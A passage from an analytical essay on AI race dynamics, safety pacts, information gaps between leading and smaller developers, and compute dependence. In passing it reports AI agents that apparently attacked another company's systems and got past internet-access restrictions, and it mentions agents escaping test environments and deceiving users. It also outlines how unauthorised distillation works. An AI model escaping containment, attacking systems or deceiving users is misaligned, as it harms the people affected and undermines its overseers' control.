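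A company that is behind might accept stricter inspections than the leader does, or agree to a pact that preserves the leader's advantage. Followers tend to resent such pacts, but one could be a good bargain for a company that would otherwise probably lose everything.

Payments go in opposite directions in the two examples because the pacts do different things. Aarne and Petrie's pact gives both sides equal shares, which favors the laggard. In the other example, the pact cuts the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 5%, so the leaders have to compensate it. Before a follower asks for money, it should work out which kind of pact it is being offered. A ceiling that only the leaders have reached already favors followers, and the leaders could reasonably expect something in return. Aarne and Petrie probably make the laggard look too eager, since they admit that most states would rather lose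 to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and most companies surely would too.

### Whether caution spreads by itself

A pact would be unnecessary if developers became careful by copying successful rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tests this with an evolutionary model in which players tend to imitate whoever is doing best. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Unsafe players develop faster but may lose everything they have earned in a setback.

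The results depend on how long the race is. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, a group in which everyone is safe does better than a group in which everyone is unsafe once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only at a much higher risk. With *N* teams and a speed advantage of *v*, that risk is

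1 − 1/(*NHv*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

| Teams | Safety is better for the group above | Safety spreads by itself above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, all developers would gain from being careful, but imitation leads them to neglect safety. The range widens as more teams enter, because one unsafe team can beat all the careful ones. Players who copy their opponent's choices do little to promote safety in a short race, because an opponent that skips precautions from the start gets an early lead and keeps it.

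In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and retaliation works better. Under Han and colleagues' most common settings, without outside monitoring, players who copy their opponent can compete with unsafe ones at any risk above 25%. A follower therefore has less to fear from rivals who cheat in a long race, and less to gain by cheating itself.

It isn't clear whether AI developers are in a long race or a short one. They earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their current models, which suggests a long race. But their leaders talk about AI that could soon improve itself, and a company that expects this has reason to treat the race as short.

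The model leaves out harm to the public, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophe. At a 20% risk, the level in the follower's example if the pact collapses, Han and colleagues find that everyone in a short race should go as fast as possible. They reach this result because they count only the benefits to the developers. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same when they included setbacks that hurt the other racers. A founder may reasonably accept a 20% chance of losing the company, but that doesn't make it acceptable to impose a 20% chance of disaster on everyone else.

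### Do players take more risks when they are behind?

If developers that are behind are especially likely to cut corners, a pact that leaves them out is more dangerous than it looks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, from 172 pairs in a simplified race. Each person ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

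A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The winner got 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices the winner had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

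Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions came true. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played.

The finding in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Together, these results are weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

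The game's rules may also have produced the pattern. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player sure of losing could choose unsafe development and collect the extra points without risk. A real developer that is behind and neglects safety can have an accident whether or not it wins the race.

The players' response to each other was clearer. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this doesn't prove one choice caused the next. But if players were imitating each other, a pact has to catch cheating early, because one member's cheating will encourage the rest to cheat.

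Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were only about three points apart, at 86.5% and 83.6%. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that its company's boss liked taking risks, it chose unsafe development less often when last (50.2%) than when leading (63.2%). This reversal could simply be because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the most reckless players tend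 to end up in front.

Adding players did not consistently make the models more reckless. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16.2% with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. But adding players also changed the payoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of players.

The models may not have understood the game at all. When Pham and colleagues questioned another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not test Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, in this way. Their results are a poor guide to how the people who run Mistral or Meta would behave.

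### What the models leave out

Most of these models have one race with one winner. A smaller developer may care more about next year's customers than about a final prize. Mistral, for example, can sell AI systems to European governments for years without winning the race. A pact that drove away those customers could leave it worse off even if the pact made a disaster less likely. If customers valued the extra safety, signing could bring in enough business to cover its cost.

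The models also assume that precautions slow a developer down. Many do, but a company that keeps its AI agents properly contained may avoid an accident that would have stopped its work for weeks, as OpenAI found in July. Some safety work also makes products better, since businesses don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done. A follower would need little persuasion to take such precautions.

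In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But accidents like the one at OpenAI can happen long before anyone has won, and followers can cause them too. This risk gives the leaders a better reason than the race itself to want followers in a pact, particularly if the pact covers testing and security as well as speed.

The follower in the worked example also decides only once and then keeps its word. A real follower can sign for a year, see whether the leaders slow down, and leave if they don't. This makes joining less risky for the follower but makes the pact less reliable for the leaders, who may slow down for a year and then see the follower leave just as it catches up. The leaders could ask for a long notice period or hold back part of any compensation until the end of the term.

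## What a smaller developer cannot see

A follower can leave a pact when the leaders break it, but only if it notices the breach. Economists call this problem information asymmetry, where one side knows more than the other. Mistral can test the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell, but it can't test the ones they haven't released, find out how often those models misbehave, or read the leaders' plans.

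### Ability, danger and intent

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It had begun releasing Astra only five days earlier. A smaller developer that tested Astra to see how far behind OpenAI it was would therefore have underestimated the gap. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but the manuscripts don't show how many attempts failed, what the work cost or how good the model is at anything else.

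The hidden part of the gap may be growing. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said the companies' next models beat every released system at mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never go on sale. t3n's *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026) reports that OpenAI published some internal measurements of its models' abilities for the first time in November. These measurements help, but OpenAI chose what to measure and publish.

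Outsiders find it hard to judge how dangerous a model is, even when it is on sale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Yet Astra scored 0% on the cybersecurity test that Mistral Large 4 did so well on, because Astra declined some of the tasks. A follower that trusted that score would have thought Astra harmless.

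Developers are also slow to learn about accidents at other companies. OpenAI itself did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. It disclosed this the next day and published its full technical report more than five weeks later, on 26 August. In the meantime, other developers running similar tests had to guess at much of what had gone wrong. In September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and that it was not the only company without one.

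The leaders' intentions are the hardest to discover, partly because the leaders may not have settled them. According to Exame, the options under discussion include keeping future models inside the company and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Mistral could catch up if OpenAI stopped training, but OpenAI could pull further ahead, unnoticed by outsiders, if it kept its best model private and used it for research. For the first few months, both choices would look much the same to Mistral, which would see only that OpenAI had released nothing new.

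### How much a call to slow down proves

A follower that can't see the danger might rely on the leaders' warnings. Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change its mind:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) / P(warning)

Suppose a follower thinks it 50% likely that AI has become dangerous enough to need a slowdown. If the danger is real, a leader would call for a slowdown 90% of the time. If it isn't, the leader would still call for one 60% of the time, perhaps to hold back competitors or to make its products sound powerful. In 100 such cases, the leader would call for a slowdown 45 times when the danger is real and 30 times when it isn't. The danger is real in 45 of those 75 cases, so a call raises the follower's estimate only from 50% to 60%.

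A company's claim is much more persuasive when backed by a costly signal, an act so expensive that the company would be unlikely to take it unless the claim were true. If a follower initially sees a 50% chance that a danger is real, and the leader would take such an act 50% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, then seeing the act raises the follower's estimate to 25/27.5, or 91%.

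| What the leader does | Chance if danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a slowdown | 90% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| Makes no call | 10% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Takes a costly act | 50% | 5% | 91% | 53% |
| Takes no costly act | 50% | 95% | 34% | 6% |

With these numbers, a leader's silence is more informative than its call, because a leader that saw real danger would rarely keep quiet. The starting probability also matters a lot. If a sceptic like Mensch began at 10%, even seeing a leader give something up would bring him only to about even odds, so he and Amodei could reason equally well from the same events and still disagree.

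Several leaders making the same call add less evidence than one might expect. Three independent calls would raise a follower's belief from 50% to 77%. But Altman and Musk backed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and if they would have done so whatever the facts, the follower should stay at 60%, the level after Amodei's call alone. In the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international way to slow AI down. They know the technology, but their support may be less independent than it looks, since Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

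Conditional offers are also easy to make. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that when an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Anthropic's later offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same is more specific, but it too requires nothing of Anthropic until the rivals accept. The American government made acceptance look unlikely when Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause," because China would not.

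Individuals can send costly signals too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, reportedly before his shares had vested, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. A single resignation is weak evidence, since a company with thousands of employees is likely to have someone who believes this, whether or not it is true. Hubinger's admission is harder to dismiss, because a senior employee has reason not to say such things about his own company.

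### The pauses of August and September

The leaders also paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after one of its agents got past restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused training and some other work on its most capable models. Within days it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

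These steps slow a company down in a race where the leaders are only months apart, and a company that thought the risks imaginary would be unlikely to take all of them. But the August pause is weak evidence that the whole industry is moving too fast. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so it would probably have stopped to repair its test environment whether the whole industry was moving too fast or, as Mensch says, OpenAI had merely been careless. If the chance of a pause was 90% in the first case and 80% in the second, a follower who was 50% confident that everyone needs to slow down should be only 53% confident after the pause.

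OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the fault was in the model's behaviour and OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to release in October. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame, about seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. Software companies often postpone faulty products without thinking that their industry is in danger. If a leader would shelve a model like this 30% of the time when there was no wider danger and 50% of the time when there was, a smaller developer that had put the chance of wider danger at 50% should raise it only to about 63% after seeing the model shelved.

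Sceptics doubt that the leaders are sincere at all. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Warnings about AI have also brought publicity before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and the announcement brought the model far more attention than it would otherwise have had. OpenAI released the full version that November, and no obvious disaster followed.

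Bores's evidence is good reason to doubt that OpenAI wants strict regulation. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technology is, since a company can fear what it builds and still prefer to choose its own auditor. Together, the pauses probably show that OpenAI and Anthropic find their newest models hard to control. Mistral can infer much less from them about whether its own, weaker models need the same treatment.

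### When more knowledge makes a race worse

It would be natural to conclude that everyone should know more. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in their race can become more reckless when they learn how capable they and their rivals are. The table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams and an enmity of 0.7, calculated from their formulas:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 0.5) | Skill matters more (µ = 2) |
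|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 64% | 0% |
| Only its own | 80% | 24% |
| Everyone's | 76% | 31% |

In both columns, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it is more careful. When each team knows only its own capability, the race is most dangerous if both are weak, whereas when the teams know everything, it is most dangerous if they are close in capability. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so full knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the right-hand column.

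In that race the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two states compete and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness. With a lead of *d*, the chance is

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)).

Luck matters less as *m* rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 50. The advice therefore depends on *m*. In one example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, where each developer knows only its own capability, only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a small lead is worth less, which gives close rivals less reason to cut corners. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe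 as private knowledge.

They illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War and after:

- In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The Americans hurried and launched their own four months later.
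- South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how close it was, did not start a race.
- Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have agreed not to try to catch up.

Four cases chosen to fit a theory can't test it, and each has other explanations. South Africa, for example, had no neighbour able to race it. But the pattern suggests that openness affects followers differently depending on how far behind they are. If Mistral learned that OpenAI's hidden models were two years ahead, it would have less reason to gamble on overtaking OpenAI. If xAI learned that it was only a month behind, it might drop whatever precautions were slowing it down. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when competitors believe that progress will be fast, as the leading AI developers do. So openness may be riskiest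 among the companies closest to the front.

### Knowledge that holds a pact together

A pact gives developers another reason to want openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that agree to develop AI no faster than safety research advances. Each keeps to the agreement because it expects that cheating would lead the other to race. But a firm's newest models stay hidden until it releases them, so a firm that cheats gets a head start. Suppose safety advances at half the speed at which the firms could develop AI. A firm that goes at full speed for six months before anyone notices gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts to race.

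Whether the pact survives depends on the danger as well as the delay in detecting cheating. If the danger is low, neither firm will hold back, however quickly it could detect cheating. If the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to hold back whatever the other does, so secrecy does no harm. Between these extremes, the pact lasts only if hidden work is discovered soon enough.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the same economists, gives a less encouraging result. It assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects the other may never stop. Each would like to stop second, after making sure that its rival has stopped, and better monitoring reduces what it loses by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with a moderate level of trust, improving the monitoring can destroy an arrangement in which both firms stop early, and only much faster detection restores it. A pact with slow, partial inspections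 could therefore do worse than one with no inspections.

All these models are about knowing how far a rival has got, but knowing how it got there has a different effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would bear all the extra danger that its own research created.

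The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, and Gan presents the whole calibration as illustrative. He also notes that real openness falls short because developers publish late, keep some research back, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A leader that shared its methods would also give up its lead, which is probably the main reason not to expect it to share them. The result is still useful to a follower because it suggests that sharing methods could calm a race, even though sharing scores would intensify it.

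### What followers hide in turn

Followers also keep secrets. A developer seeking investment has a reason to exaggerate its capabilities, as Khrushchev did, and one facing regulation has a reason to sound harmless. Mensch may have believed that the American lead was small, as he told CNBC, but the leaders should be as sceptical of such claims as he is of their warnings.

A developer can't easily bluff about an open-weight model it has released, because anyone can test it. But outsiders can't test its next model, and the weights don't show what data the developer used or where its ideas came from. Some followers may have particular reason to hide the source of their ideas.

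Followers learn much of what a leader knows by legitimate means. Researchers publish papers, though they tend to publish less as they get closer to the goal. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when the Americans began to keep theirs secret. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Mistral's founders learned to train large models at Google DeepMind and Meta, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Former employees can't lawfully take trade secrets, but they remember which experiments failed, and that alone can save a follower months.

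Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more contentious. Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, explains how a developer might do it without permission. The developer sends the stronger model prompts designed to draw out useful answers, including its reasoning, then uses those answers as training data or as a standard for grading its own model's answers. The smaller model picks up many of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

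In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's skills in areas such as programming, and Google reported an increase in distillation attacks in late 2025 without naming anyone. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on preventing distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders can't easily check these competitors' accusations, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' own records of who used their models and what they asked.

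The arrangement shows that the leaders can share information quickly when followers threaten their business. A small developer that has copied nothing, but sends Claude thousands of questions to compare it with its own model, could look a lot like a distiller. If one leader warned the other two, the developer might lose access to all three.

A smaller developer can only distil a model it can access. If the leaders keep their best models internal, they hide what those models can do and prevent others from distilling them. Distillation is also a poor way to learn about a model's dangers. The copy may acquire a skill without the safeguards around it, and the developer who made the copy won't have seen the tests in which the original went wrong.

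Leaders could instead trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the developer that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, since it promises help with civilian nuclear power to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Mistral might benefit from such a trade if it got a leader's methods for containing agents and only had to give up a kind of model it was years from building.

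### What outsiders would learn from the remedies

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would see more than anyone outside a leading developer sees now. According to Holland & Knight, the evaluators would check whether a company followed its own rules, judge how its models behaved and report incidents as they happened. Each company can invite evaluators without an agreement with its competitors, so this step carries little antitrust risk.

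Smaller developers might not see much of what the evaluators find. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom American regulators station inside large banks, and those officials keep most of their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Other banks and most depositors learned this only afterwards, when the Federal Reserve published a review. If AI evaluators worked the same way, Mistral would be no better informed than it is today. METR's review of Anthropic is a more hopeful precedent, because METR published its estimate of how much the company had sped up.

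A follower could learn a good deal about the danger of hidden models, and something about their abilities, from even a short public summary. It would learn less about a company's intentions, because even if evaluators sat in on planning meetings, no company would let them publish its plans.

Published incident reports would reach the most followers, because a follower could use them without joining an alliance or pact. But a follower would learn little from them about a model's general capabilities, and could easily misread them. A developer that reports ten incidents may be more careless than one that reports two, or it may be looking harder. Reports are more informative when an outsider with access confirms that the company hasn't left out any incidents, so they work best alongside embedded evaluators.

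Verifying a pause would most directly show what the leaders are doing. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, as Felstead notes. An inspector could then publish one line confirming that the pact's members had stopped, without revealing anything about their models. A follower outside the pact could then tell a real pause from a quiet month. It would also know when to speed up, so the leaders may want to keep the confirmation private.

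The audits under the White House Accord examine safety controls. Mistral could learn from a clean audit that OpenAI guards its models well, but not how fast OpenAI is improving them. The audits also set no limit on speed, and in Gan's model they don't slow the race at all.

A smaller developer that wants more than summaries of safety findings will probably have to join a pact. Members could receive the evaluators' detailed findings on how agents escape their test environments or deceive users, which would help a company that lacks the resources to find the same faults itself. The leaders would want to leave out anything that helped a rival build stronger models, but this is often hard to separate from the safety findings. For example, an explanation of how an agent broke out of its test environment also partly explains what made it so capable.

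## Shared compute and dependence on rivals

A developer can fairly easily hide an unreleased model from its rivals, but not from the company that runs its chips, which is often a rival or an investor in one. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google also competes with Anthropic. A smaller developer that rents computing power from any of the three is therefore paying a leading AI developer or one of its investors.

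### Five kinds of dependence

| Tie | What the supplier can see | What it can withhold | What the follower can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a cloud company that backs a rival | Number of chips, hours and power used | Extra capacity, discounts, renewal | Write software that also runs on another cloud |
| Renting a rival's own data centre | The same, and it has physical access to the machines | The whole site, if the contract allows | Encrypt the model's weights and train the best models elsewhere |
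| Taking a chip maker's investment | Orders, and whatever shareholders learn | Early deliveries when chips are scarce | Refuse exclusive terms |
| Pooling a public cluster | Project plans and usage reports | Time on the machines | Agree on each partner's share in advance |
| Building on a rival's model | Prompts and answers, unless the contract limits this | The model and its newer versions | Support several models and keep an open-weight one ready |

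A cloud provider can learn about a customer's AI training without reading the customer's files. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can use mostly information they already have to tell large-scale training from everyday use and to estimate how much compute a job took. If a provider shared this information with a leader it had invested in, the leader could guess when a follower's next model would be ready. A contract can forbid such sharing, but the follower would struggle to detect a breach.

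Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well as Mistral. Its power lies mostly in deciding who gets scarce chips first, and it is likely to supply its biggest customers before Mistral.

The owner of a public cluster usually has no competing model, but it has other users waiting. In 2022 Hugging Face and hundreds of volunteer researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model, on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer, using 384 Nvidia processors for almost four months. Mistral Large 4 needed ten times as many processors. A company also can't plan its products around a public cluster when the committee that allocates time may give the next slot to someone else, such as climate scientists.

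### A leader that rents from a laggard

A stronger developer sometimes depends on a weaker one for compute. SpaceX owns xAI, which lags well behind Anthropic, yet in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*.

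The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), reports terms from the two companies' stock-market filings. Anthropic pays a lower fee for the first two months, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and also gets some of the capacity of the newer Colossus 2. The total could reach $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic needed the chips quickly because it had planned for its business to grow tenfold in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold growth, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. SpaceX had chips to spare because Colossus 1 mixes several types of processor, which made it a poor place to train Grok. Anthropic uses it mainly to answer customers' requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't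 be used*. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year, but after the deal he said that its work on making Claude good for humanity had impressed him.

To serve customers from Colossus 1, Anthropic has to put Claude's weights on machines in a building that belongs to SpaceX, a competitor. Encryption can reduce the risk of theft, but SpaceX could still switch off the power. SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year if it drove Anthropic away, which probably protects Anthropic better than anything in the contract. Mistral can't protect itself this way because few suppliers would suffer much from losing its business. Its whole €3 billion funding round would cover less than three months of Anthropic's rent.

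A rich laggard such as xAI can also gain influence by supplying a leader with compute. If SpaceX can end the contract as quickly as Anthropic can, Musk could use negotiations over a safety pact to threaten to take back the chips. Anthropic would then have three months to find replacements or limit how much its customers use Claude.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an American order temporarily cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied by nationality, regardless of how anyone had used the models, so a foreign customer could have done nothing to avoid it. A French company that had built its product on Fable 5 could fall back on a weaker Claude model. It could also switch to OpenAI or Google, but only because the order applied to a single AI developer.

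A follower that trains its own models avoids this problem, but it may still rent its chips from an American cloud company. The American government already restricts exports of advanced chips and could also try to restrict foreigners' use of chips in American data centres. If that happened, Mistral would keep the weights of its finished models but might have to interrupt the training of the next one.

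### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool, lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In April 2026 it partnered with SpaceX to use its chips. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

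OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but refused to provide any new models in the meantime. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, and Cursor did not get it.

The harm to Cursor was fairly small, since OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. Programmers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Even so, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure".

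On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes Astra and adds protections covering how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Cursor kept the OpenAI models it already had but waited three months for the new ones.

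OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres. Whatever the reason, SpaceX clearly had more to offer OpenAI than a small independent company would have, so a follower shouldn't expect the same reprieve.

Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude over reports of a sale, but it kept supplying Cursor even after a competitor had bought it. One likely reason is that Anthropic was by then renting SpaceX's chips, which gave it an incentive to avoid a quarrel. Cursor was also a large customer for Claude.

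### Threats, promises and penalties

A follower can't easily threaten to leave a pact if another member supplies its chips. In the earlier example, a follower got 0.396 by staying out of a pact that held without it and 0.318 by joining. Suppose its supplier belongs to the pact and might cut it off for refusing to join, and that losing the chips would reduce its chance of finishing first from 20% to 5%. If the risk of disaster stays at 10%, a follower that refuses and loses its chips gets 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.302, which is less than it would get by joining.

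The follower should then join if it thinks its supplier is at least 82% likely to cut off its compute otherwise. The leaders would not have to pay it to join. But the supplier has some reason not to carry out the threat, because it would lose a customer. If several members cut off the follower together, they would also risk breaking antitrust law.

Shared compute also makes a promise to slow down easier to check. Mistral could allow its cloud provider to confirm that it had run no large training job that month, without showing anyone its models or data. The method has two main weaknesses:

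- Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use from outside, because much of the work consists of running the model and scoring its answers.
- Each supplier sees only its own chips. A developer that rents from four companies can pause at one and continue at another, so the pact needs reports from all four.

A smaller developer with several compute suppliers is harder to bully but also harder to trust. It can solve the trust problem by letting all its suppliers report to the same inspector.

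Small training runs are easiest to hide among a large number of chips. The 3,800 processors that trained Mistral Large 4 would make up less than 2% of Colossus 1. A leading developer could probably hide a run of that size, though it would gain little from one. A small developer would find it harder to hide its biggest run, which takes up much more of its capacity.

A supplier can punish a developer for cheating by cutting off its chips, but a long notice period weakens the penalty. With 90 days' notice, the developer might finish its training run before losing the chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips with built-in security processors that could enforce rules, for example by requiring a valid licence to operate. They warn that one group of countries could build a flaw into the licence system and use it to restrict another group's chips. To prevent this, each side could supply its own security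 processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results.

Inspectors would also have to test finished chips. By Aarne and Petrie's figures, if someone had tampered with 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one in every thousand of all chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip. That might deter a government from tampering on a large scale, but a thief who wants to copy one model may need only one compromised chip.

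A supplier that competes with its customer shouldn't decide whether the customer has cheated, since it would benefit from finding that it had. An outside inspector could decide instead, and the supplier could enforce the decision.

If a follower avoids pacts but already trains on a leader's chips, it has less to bargain with when that leader offers to buy it. In an alliance of followers, a shared data centre gives the partners a reason to stay together, but the partner that owns the site can lock the others out. The partners should agree on what happens to the chips if the alliance ends, ideally before anyone pays for them.

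### How the price of compute affects safety

A supplier can influence safety without cutting anyone off, simply by changing its prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that spends *x* on performance and *y* on safety achieves

*p* = *Bx*^β and *s* = *Ay*^α/*p*^θ.

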